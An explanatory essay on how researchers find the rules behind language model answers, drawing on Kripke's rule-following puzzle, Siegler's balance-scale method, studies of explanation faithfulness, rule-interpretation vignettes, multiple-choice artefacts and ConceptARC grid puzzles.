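# Eliciting the Reasons Behind Language Model Answers on Rule-Based Tasks

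## What does it mean to ask a language model for its reasons?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. People use such models for many rule-based tasks, in which a rule fixes the correct answer, such as adding two numbers, finding the pattern in a puzzle, or deciding whether somebody broke a regulation. Researchers mostly grade these tasks by forced-choice scoring, which considers only which of a fixed set of answers the model selected (an option, a yes or no, or a point on a scale). The score shows how often the model was right but not which rule produced its answers, and a model can be right for a reason that will fail on the next input.

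One way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. A stated reason is whatever the model writes about why it answered as it did. The rule followed is the rule that actually describes how the model's answers depend on its inputs, whether or not the model can put it into words. The stated reason can differ from the rule followed, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this.

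### Three kinds of rule-based task

In some tasks the solver has to discover the rule. A grid puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out what turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then do the same to a new grid. In a study built on ConceptARC, a set of such puzzles, researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used a simpler task in which models read short strings of words and digits, each labelled True or False, and had to label one more. The labels followed a hidden rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'".

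In other tasks, the solver is given the rule and has to interpret it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, described a restaurant with a sign reading "No Dogs Permitted", which the owner put up to stop unruly pets from disturbing the customers. Derek, who is blind, comes in with his well-trained guide dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Another guest, Bill, brings a naughty pet monkey, which the wording allows even though it defeats the purpose. People and models rated how far they agreed that the guest broke the rule. Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of the people and of all four models in the first experiment.

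Some tasks, such as addition, only require carrying out a known procedure. The rule and its application to 68 + 57 are undisputed, but it is unclear whether a solver that answers 125 used the procedure or reached the answer some other way.

So "the reason" differs in each case. For the strings, it is the rule itself, and stating that rule in words is called articulation. For the guide dog, it is an explanation of why the rule does or does not cover the case. The model can give this explanation as a free-form justification, in its own words, with or after the answer. For addition, the reason is the steps in the calculation.

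### Why a right answer leaves the rule open

Take five labelled strings:

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| lamp river stone cat 4 | True |
| moon table green fork 7 | True |
| bird sugar cloud rope 2 | True |
| pig dog lamp chair lizard | False |
| snow train apple king door | False |

The rules "contains a digit" and "the last item is a digit" both fit all five examples. A model using either rule will also label new strings correctly, as long as each one ends in a digit or contains none. The rules give different answers for "rope 3 cloud bird sugar", which is True under the first and False under the second. If the author of the task had "contains a digit" in mind, that is the intended rule and the other is unintended, but the five examples don't favour either.

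The obvious remedy is to include such strings in the test. Sherburn and colleagues did this with 15 kinds of altered input, including capital letters, misspellings, synonyms, and words moved to another position. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", testing whether capitals matter requires a string with "DOG" in it. But no test can include every string that would distinguish one rule from another. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with perfect accuracy on "contains the word 'lizard'" could be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in no test string.

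In principle, labelled examples barely narrow down which rule a solver is using. If there are N possible strings, there are 2^N ways to label them True or False. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining labellings, so 2^(N−k) remain after k examples. For five-word strings drawn from a list of a thousand words, N is 10^15, so it hardly matters whether k is 32 or ten thousand. Testing is still possible in practice because nearly all of the remaining labellings have no short description, and we can set those aside by assuming that a solver prefers simple rules. Sherburn and colleagues accept a model that comes as close as feasible to the known rule, for instance one that is at least 90% accurate on kinds of alteration it did not see in training. The assumption is reasonable, but it can't decide between the two rival rules for the five strings above, because both are short.

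The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its general form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because what she has always meant by "+" is not plus but quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
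x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Sider's course handout, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's point that a person learning to add has had "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect. He asks what fact about her makes it the case that she meant plus. The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of the "tabair", which is any table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair at its base. If someone has never seen a table there, their past uses of "table" fit "tabair" just as well.

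Studying language models requires only the premise of Kripke's sceptical argument, that a finite list of right answers fits more than one rule. It does not require the sceptic's conclusion that there is no fact about which rule a person is following, and so no such thing as meaning anything by a word. Philosophers have argued about that conclusion for forty years.

The replies to the sceptic are still useful because they resemble ways of investigating a model. One reply appeals to dispositions, to what the woman would have answered had someone asked her earlier. A researcher can ask a model thousands of times, which rules out quus with its threshold at 57 but not the same function with a higher threshold. The philosopher James Shaw, in Verheggen's volume, answers that addition is the most regular continuation of the sums already done, which is the preference for simple rules again. Sider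 lists the reply that she has always used a certain method, adding in columns and carrying, which is roughly what a researcher hopes to find by examining the model's internals.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past sums. They also report behavior that looks much like quus. Models trained on additions up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse gradually, if at all, because more digits make the input longer without changing the rule. That inference is open to doubt, because they also cite work showing that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents the positions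 of digits and how the data are formatted. The models may therefore have learned the right rule and executed it badly. On either reading, the scores within the trained range did not indicate that accuracy would drop beyond it.

### How a model writes an answer and a reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, x₁ … xₜ, it computes a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Nunes and colleagues explain that sampling depends on a setting called temperature. At low temperatures, the sampling step picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it is more likely to pick less probable ones. The model computes the probabilities from the input text through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called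 its activations.

The label "True" is one such token. If somebody then asks the model why it chose that label, it generates the explanation the same way, with each token conditional on the examples, the label and the question. The model can draw on activations from earlier in the text, so its explanation could report how it chose the label, but nothing in the procedure requires this. It could instead give an explanation that usually follows such a question, and Sherburn and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a model that introspects from one that writes the most likely next words. With labelled strings, the model may also solve the puzzle again, because the examples are still in the text, and state the rule it finds the second time.

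A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Sherburn and colleagues wrote some by hand as demonstrations. In the one for the rule "contains a French word", they note that no single word distinguishes the True strings, identify French words in several of them, find none in the False strings, and then state the rule. These demonstrations did not reliably improve labelling by the models of the time. Reasoning models, which came later, produce a chain of thought by default, and their training shapes it. The probabilities of a model's possible answers depend on the chain of thought before them, so the chain can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Experiments are needed to determine whether it did so in a given case.

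### Four ways of getting at the reasons

To find out how a model labelled the five strings, a researcher could keep using forced-choice scoring, move the digit to different positions, and see when the label changes. The guide dog study takes this approach, varying wording and purpose independently to see how much each affects the answers. The method doesn't rely on the model's explanations, but researchers have to think of a rival rule before they can test for it.

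A researcher can also ask the model to write out a rule or justification. This can produce a rule that nobody had thought of, but writing a rule is harder than recognising one. On the three rules that it applied best, GPT-4, a 2023 model, chose the right description out of two every time, but wrote a correct one itself in about 72% of cases. Choosing between two descriptions is also a forced choice, and Sherburn and colleagues suspect that a model could do this by picking whichever option looks more like the strings.

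The chain of thought is another source. It can be compared to what psychologists call a think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while working on a problem. Finally, the researcher can question the model after it answers, which yields a retrospective report. The researcher can then ask follow-up questions, such as whether the label would have been True if the digit had been in second place.

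Researchers disagree about whether the last three are worth anything. Nunes and colleagues think that models, like people, are unreliable introspectors. Nobody learns how light striking the eye becomes visual experience by asking someone to introspect, and asking a model to explain its abilities is, they write, "bound to mislead". Sherburn and colleagues are more hopeful because models increasingly have the concepts to describe their own processing at a high level, and because earlier work found them fairly well calibrated about what they know. The disagreement is partly about what one asks for. It is a lot to expect anyone to explain the machinery behind their answers, but it is more modest to ask whether the wording of the sign or its purpose decided Derek's case, and the answer can be checked.

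### Faithful, plausible and merely correct

The standard terms for that check come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

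They therefore argue that people cannot establish faithfulness by rating explanations. Someone who could see that an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decided.

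Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out marking explanations against a human answer key, because a method has to be able to explain wrong answers too. Their point relies on the distinction between what caused an answer and what would justify it as correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) similarly states that a correct argument for a task's solution is independent of how the model reached its decision. Suppose a model labels "rope 3 cloud bird sugar" False and explains that the last item is not a digit. If the intended rule is "contains a digit", this is a bad justification, but it may well be a faithful report of how the model decided. "8 and 7 make 15, write 5 and carry 1" is the start of a correct justification for the answer 125, even if the model never carried anything.

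Justifications are especially easy to produce for interpretation tasks. A fluent model can argue that Derek broke the rule because the sign says dogs, or that he didn't because the sign is there to prevent disturbance, depending on which verdict it has given. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) counts justification and persuasion among the ordinary uses of human explanation, along with teaching and finding out which part of a process to blame, and both are legitimate. A restaurant owner deciding whether to let Derek in needs a good justification and can judge it without knowing anything about the model, but anyone who wants to predict the model's verdict on the next guest needs to know what caused its verdict on Derek.

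Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and loses information, so the two will differ for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### What to check a reason against

Sherburn and colleagues describe two sources of ground truth. One is the model's behaviour across many inputs. By this standard, a stated rule is faithful if it accurately describes the model's answers on a wide range of new examples, including unusual ones. If the model gives the rule as "contains a digit" but then labels "rope 3 cloud bird sugar" False, the rule has failed. This is a counterfactual test because it changes the input and checks whether the new answer matches what the stated reason predicts.

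A model's behaviour can show which rule it follows without showing the process it uses. Adding in columns and counting up one by one give the same sums, so the sums alone can't show which method was used. Many tests of faithfulness still rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

The other source is the model's activations, which can in principle distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers. Using them requires access to the model's internals, and working out what they represent, component by component, is slow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every available test of faithfulness as a proxy, since nobody observes the decision process directly, and notes that the results of different proxies can vary with the task and the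 model. Sherburn and colleagues suggest combining the two sources by first establishing from behaviour that a model follows a known rule, then checking whether it uses the same internal components to label a string and to state the rule.

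## How much can scored answers alone reveal about the rule behind them?

Scored answers can reveal a lot if researchers choose questions on which different rules lead to different mistakes. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler based his rule assessment method on this idea in "Three Aspects of Cognitive Development" (1976) and in further work in 1981. He used it to find out what children understand about a balance scale without asking them for explanations.

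### Four rules for a balance scale

The scale is a beam on a pivot, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right, or balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down.

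Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

- Rule I: the side with more weights goes down. If the weights are equal, the beam balances.
- Rule II: the same, except that if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance, but guess if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

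He then sorted the possible problems into six types. The table gives one example of each, with the answer each rule predicts. The answers under Rule IV are correct.

| Problem type | Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 3 weights, peg 2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 2 | left | left | left | left |
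| Distance | 3 weights, peg 3 | 3 weights, peg 1 | balance | left | left | left |
| Conflict-weight | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 3 weights, peg 1 | 2 weights, peg 4 | left | left | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | balance |

The overall score is a poor guide to which rule a child is using. If a test has equal numbers of each problem type, Rule I earns 50%, while Rules II and III both earn 67% on average. The errors easily distinguish Rule II from Rule III, because a child using Rule II gets every conflict-weight problem right and every other conflict problem wrong, whereas a child using Rule III gets about a third of each conflict type right. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III therefore drops from 100% to about 33% on conflict-weight problems, so a lower score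 on those problems can reflect better understanding.

A child is also unlikely to match a rule by luck. On a test with four problems of each type, a child who picks answers at random has less than one chance in a million of agreeing with Rule II on at least 20 of the 24 problems.

It is less clear how many mismatches the experimenter should tolerate before deciding that a child isn't using a rule. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) criticises Siegler's cut-off as arbitrary and offers a statistical replacement. Latent class analysis assumes that the children belong to a few unobserved groups, and that within a group the answers to different problems are independent. If group c makes up a share π_c of the children, and its members give answer a_i to problem i with probability θ_ic(a_i), then the probability of a whole set of answers is

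P(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ_c π_c × θ_1c(a₁) × … × θ_nc(aₙ)

The researcher fits this formula with two groups, then three, and so on, and tests how many groups are needed to fit the data. If one group nearly always answers "balance" on distance problems and picks the heavier side on the rest, then the analysis has found Rule I in the data without the researcher imposing it.

So forced-choice scoring can do far more than count right answers, and it works even on solvers who can't explain themselves.

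### Weighing a rule's wording against its purpose

The guide dog study by Nunes and colleagues applies the same logic to written prohibitions. Its four restaurant guests correspond to the problem types of the balance scale, and we can write down what various rules would predict for them:

| Guest | Wording only | Purpose only | Either one | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, with an unruly dog | broke it | broke it | broke it | broke it |
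| Derek, with a guide dog | broke it | didn't | broke it | didn't |
| Bill, with a naughty monkey | didn't | broke it | broke it | didn't |
| Steve, with colleagues and no animal | didn't | didn't | didn't | didn't |

Because participants answered on a scale from one to seven, the analysis can estimate how much each factor counts instead of assigning people to a column. Leaving out the terms for differences between participants, and between the old and new vignettes described below, the statistical model is

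rating = a + b·T + c·P + d·T·P

where T is 1 if the guest violated the wording and 0 otherwise, and P is the same for the purpose. Somebody who goes by the wording alone would have a large b, with c and d at zero. Somebody who requires both violations would have only a large d.

The first experiment used four prohibitions, against dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Each of the 115 human participants rated 16 short stories, or vignettes. Four models (Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) did the task 240 times each. The original vignettes had been online before the models' training ended, so a model might have memorised the published results. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching new set, and each person or model run got either the old set or the new one.

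Violating the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old vignettes and 2.78 in the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points in the old vignettes and 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones. Violating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.56 points in the old vignettes and 2.43 to 3.19 in the new ones. So on average, no model relied on wording alone or purpose alone, and memorised answers to the old vignettes can't explain the results on the new ones.

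An average can mislead, however. Suppose that half of a group goes only by the wording and the other half only by the purpose, and that everyone answers 1 or 7. The average ratings for the four guests would be 7, 4, 4 and 1, the same as if everyone gave both factors equal weight. Siegler's "The perils of averaging data over strategies" (1987) raises a similar concern about children's arithmetic.

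An even mixture of the two extreme groups would give ratings with an average standard deviation of 1.5 across the four guests. The models' averages were between 0.57 and 0.70, which suggests that they mostly did not switch between the two rules from run to run. The average for people was 1.16, so their average rating may hide more disagreement about the rule.

Nunes and colleagues had predicted that the old and new vignettes would give the same results, but people and all four models gave the wording less weight in the new ones. The difference was small for people (0.3 points). They take the result as further evidence that models grasp the concept of a rule, since the models responded to a difference too subtle for the people who wrote the vignettes to notice. That may be right, but the ratings can't show what the difference was. The old sign reads "No Dogs Permitted" and the new one "Dogs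 are forbidden". The old guest is blind and has a guide dog, while the new one has an unspecified disability and a service dog. To find out which of these details mattered, if any did, a researcher would have to guess and write more vignettes.

A second experiment used four smaller, newer models (Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash). It varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. A model that tended to write 6 or 7 after reading about a violation would give the opposite verdict on the reversed scale. Instructions and scale both changed the size of the effects, but wording and purpose still affected the ratings in every condition. The models' average ratings also still correlated strongly with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.775).

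### Why the study left out written justifications

Nunes and colleagues could also have asked for reasons, as Flanagan and colleagues did in one condition of an earlier human study (2023). Some participants in that study had to answer within four seconds. Others had to wait 15 seconds and justify each answer in a short paragraph, and they relied more on the rule's wording and less on its purpose than the participants who had to hurry.

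When Nunes and colleagues adapted this study for language models, they dropped the justification. They worried that a request to reflect would prompt a chain of thought, which can change a model's performance, and they wanted to keep the output length fixed. A valid answer was a single token, the number on the scale. They told the model either that it had four seconds or that it must reflect for 15, but it had the same amount of processing for its one token in both cases, so any change in its answers must have come from the mention of time.

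One good reason to leave explanations out is that asking for a justification might change how the model reaches its answer. The researcher would then have reasons for an answer that the model would not otherwise have given. Psychologists call this problem reactivity when it occurs in people. A justification written after the number can't affect that number, but a prompt that announces it in advance might, and the justification could influence later answers if it stays in the text. Among the human participants, those who waited were also the ones who wrote justifications, so the writing may account for part of their shift towards the wording.

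GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no detectable response to the remarks about time. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that a guest who violated only the wording had broken the rule in 70% of cases when told to reflect and 54% when told to hurry. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 98% and 89%. All four of the newer models responded in some way, two of them in the same direction as people. Nunes and colleagues regard a lack of response to the time remarks as a sign of competence, and an exact copy of the human pattern as a possible sign of memorisation. But a model that has never seen the human results could produce the same pattern, with the same answer tokens, by working out how a hurried person would answer.

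The last experiment varied how much the models could reason. Five models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B) answered 60 times at each of three levels of "reasoning effort" (low, medium and high), a setting that controls how much text a model may write before answering. Wording and purpose mattered at every level, and for three of the models the setting made no detectable difference. GPT-OSS was somewhat more likely to find a violation at low effort. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the wording fell from 0.792 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort, on a scale where 1 means that the wording fully determined the verdict. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, as people seem to, without working through a series of steps.

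That conclusion assumes that high effort produced more reasoning, which it often may not have. In a small set of extra runs, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a reasoning text for only 3 of its 24 answers at high effort. If the other 21 are typical, the experiment mostly compared Sonnet answers written without reasoning to other Sonnet answers written without reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a reasoning text for most questions, so the objection is weaker for Gemini.

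The same extra runs bear on whether scores or explanations are better evidence. Nunes and colleagues prefer scores because they distrust introspection. The reasoning texts they read tended to rely on the rule's wording, even in cases that violated only its purpose, and few mentioned the purpose at all. Yet purpose clearly affected every model's ratings, so the ratings may reflect an influence that the texts left out. The sample was small, though, and a text that relies on the wording may be accurate for a case in which the model did go by the wording.

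In their closing discussion, Nunes and colleagues say that future research should assume models have some real conceptual competence and explain where they still differ from people. They are puzzled that a model's judgments of concrete cases are sometimes unrelated to the traits it shows on abstract questions, and that the spread of its answers remained narrow even after they tuned each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. They also suggest comparing models of different sizes from the same family to see whether memorisation decreases as models grow.

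### Right choices without the rule, and wrong choices with it

Unlike most tests of language models, vignette ratings offer the same possible answers for every item. This is an advantage because the options in an ordinary multiple-choice test differ from question to question and can give the answer away.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options but not the questions from three standard knowledge tests, which ranged from grade-school science to graduate subjects. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on the grade-school test, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. Without the questions, letting the models reason first improved their scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 of 36 when they could see the questions.

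Balepur and colleagues argue that models that score well without seeing the question often aren't cheating. They sorted 180 reasoning texts by strategy and found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options, or guessed the question and answered that. On the grade-school test, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases where the model then chose correctly and 9% of those where it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some questions in training. They also treat the reasoning texts as soft evidence, although the texts passed several standard checks of faithfulness.

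An example from Balepur and colleagues shows how scores and stated reasons can be used together. The question asked which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, explaining in its reasoning text that the other items belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, and the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. The reasoning text suggested the shortcut, and this forced-choice test confirmed it. The original score could not have revealed the shortcut because the answer was correct.

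Models can also get a forced-choice question wrong after working out the correct answer. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models the same 600 problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Half the problems were arithmetic word problems and half were small deductive puzzles. The researchers marked the written reasoning by hand, separately from the final choice, and counted it as correct only if every step was right.

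On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 got 79.6% right when it could write its own answer. One multiple-choice version left out the correct number, so the right choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 still reasoned correctly in 80% of cases but chose correctly in only 16.7%. Models given this version often picked the option closest to the number they had calculated. Replacing "Something else" with "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to 32.3%, with no change to the arithmetic.

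Answer scores also far overstated how often models reasoned correctly. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, chose correctly on 83.7% of the deductive puzzles when "Something else" was always right, but reasoned correctly on only 41.8%. A solver who reaches a wrong conclusion that isn't on the list will also choose "Something else" and be marked correct.

On true-or-false arithmetic questions, the scores of Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, mostly reflect a habit of answering "True". It scored 98.3% when the correct answer was "True" and 10% when it was "False", although its reasoning was correct in 57% and 45.7% of cases respectively. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to choose an answer before solving the problem. Telling Gemma to solve it first reduced the gap between the two scores from 88 points to 13. The number of options also affected some models' scores. With eleven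 options instead of five, Gemma's arithmetic score fell by almost 22 points in one condition, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the failures are probably specific to weak models. Stronger models still had a milder version of the problem in 2025. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 100 Italian proverbs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 chose the right ending 98% of the time when it was on the list. When the right ending was missing and the correct choice was "None of the other answers", o3's accuracy fell to 86%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 77%. Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason before answering by default, dropped from 75% to 6%. Most of the strong models' errors were literal synonyms of the true ending, comparable to completing "Actions speak" with "at higher volume compared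 to speech". Mensa and colleagues also read the full reasoning of two models and found that the models often mentioned the real ending without noting that it wasn't among the options. The score in this format is therefore a misleading measure of which proverbs a model knows.

### What item design can and cannot separate

Much of this is avoidable. Using the same options for every item, as on the balance scale, prevents the options from giving the answer away, and making "True" and "False" correct equally often means that a habit of saying "True" scores only 50%. Where options have to vary, they should be of the same kind, as when Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine so that every option was an appliance. Telling the model to solve the problem first also helped, but it produces the chain of thought that Nunes and colleagues wanted to avoid. Researchers therefore have to decide whether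 to study the model's immediate answer or the answer it reaches after reasoning.

Even a perfect set of items can only show how answers depend on inputs. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale*, describe a small neural network whose answers move from Rule I to Rule II as it develops. Its answers fit the rules, as children's do, but this doesn't show that it ever consults a rule. Similarly, a language model whose ratings fit the formula above may not be consulting that formula.

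The six balance problems in the table have the same defect as the five labelled strings, because more than one rule fits all of them. Suppose a child adds the number of weights to the peg number instead of multiplying. On the conflict-balance problem, she compares 3 + 2 with 2 + 3 and correctly predicts that the beam will balance. She also gets the other five right, so she is classified as using Rule IV. She would get four weights on peg 1 against two weights on peg 2 wrong, since the products are equal but the sums are 5 and 4. Psychologists eventually included problems like this in the test, but only after somebody had thought of addition as a possible rule.

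Sometimes the answers can at least show that a rule is missing from the list. Six problems with three possible answers each allow 3⁶ = 729 patterns. Rules I, II and IV predict one pattern each, and Rule III allows 27 because children using it guess on three problems. A child whose answers repeatedly match none of these patterns is probably doing something the experimenter hasn't considered. Latent class analysis can show that a whole group of children is doing the same thing, but researchers still have to work out what it is.

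Rule III makes this harder, because a child who guesses on conflict problems can look the same as one who follows a consistent rule that isn't on the list. Siegler described children at this stage as muddling through. In *The Balance-Scale Dilemma: Either the Subject or the Experimenter Muddles Through*, Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989) addressed complaints that his method overlooks other rules and that its multiple-choice format misrepresents what people understand. They scored high-school students' answers with both the original rules and a revised set. The answers alone may not show whether a student is guessing or following a rule the experimenter has missed.

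## What does a written rule show that the score does not?

Siegler could work out a child's rule because he had four candidate rules to compare the child's answers with. A solver that writes down its rule may state one that researchers had not considered. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule for each, then graded the rules separately from the answer grids.

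The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues built in 2023 around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 items. ConceptARC is easier than ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), a related and well-known set of grid puzzles meant to measure humanlike abstract reasoning. Although building a grid isn't strictly a forced choice, the score has the same limitation because it shows only whether the grid matches the answer key.

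The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. They received the grids either as pictures or as rows of digits, with each digit standing for one of ten colours. Each answer gave the rule and then the finished grid, so the rule was part of the answer and not taken from the chain of thought. The researchers compared the models' answers with unpublished data from Moskvichev's online participants, who saw pictures, drew the output grids and wrote down their rules.

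### Four rules for one puzzle

In one puzzle, the left grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the right grid is the same except that the top and bottom shapes are gone. One participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between. The researchers graded both rules as "intended", meaning they capture the concept the puzzle was built to test.

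Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by the digit that stands for each colour, and delete the first two. This fits every example pair, but only by coincidence, since the digits are arbitrary labels. The researchers graded the rule as correct but unintended, and it produced a wrong grid on the test item. o3's rule was to delete every shape tied for the smallest size. This doesn't fit all the example pairs, so the researchers graded it as incorrect.

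In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. A participant and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-lowest digit. Gemini's was very similar. Claude and Gemini both produced the correct grid, so they would get the same score as the participant who picked the middle colour.

### Right grids with the wrong rule, and the reverse

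The table shows how the researchers graded the rules that came with correct grids. The models received digits, had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
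| People (pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

By score alone, o3 did slightly better than people. But about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade, and it includes none of these as bad rules. Among the rules that the researchers could grade, 9% were unintended or incorrect. If all the ungraded rules were bad too, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one. The 2023 experimenters also collected no rules for incorrect grids, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule but got the grid wrong.

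People saw the tasks as pictures, so they could not have used the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to read rows of numbers, which nobody has tested. They dispute the assumption that high scores on digit grids demonstrate humanlike abstraction. The digits can't explain all of o3's unintended or incorrect rules. When o3 was given pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with such a rule, although it could use Python to turn a picture back into numbers.

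The grades are also related to whether the model's grid is correct. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct in 96% of cases (264 of 275) when it stated an intended rule for a digit puzzle, but in only 55% (76 of 137) when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost identical, and Claude's are lower but show a similar gap. An unintended rule fits the examples but fails on about half of the test grids, as one would expect if it fit the examples by coincidence.

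About 61% of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that fit every example, so many of its errors were not simply failures to find a pattern. In 9% of the wrong grids, o3 stated the intended rule but applied it incorrectly. In 52%, it stated a different rule that the examples did not rule out, as with the five labelled strings.

With pictures, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 produced a correct grid for 29.2% of the items but stated an intended rule for 40.0%. The figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude. The gap was largest for o3 without Python, which got 5.6% of the grids right but stated an intended rule for about 30% of the items. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. Much of o3's trouble was in reading and redrawing the pictures,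 so its scores alone would make it seem hardly able to reason about them.

### What makes a rule unintended

Some unintended rules would be very hard to catch by scoring. In one puzzle about stacked shapes, the solver must identify the bottom shape. Claude instead picked the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This works on the examples because a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells. It would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring all of them would not have revealed the rule. Once the rule is written down, however, it is easy to design a stack in which the bottom shape is not the least dense. Unintended rules were most common for the stacking puzzles, where they made up 71% of the models' correct rules for digit grids, compared with an average of 30% across the 16 concepts.

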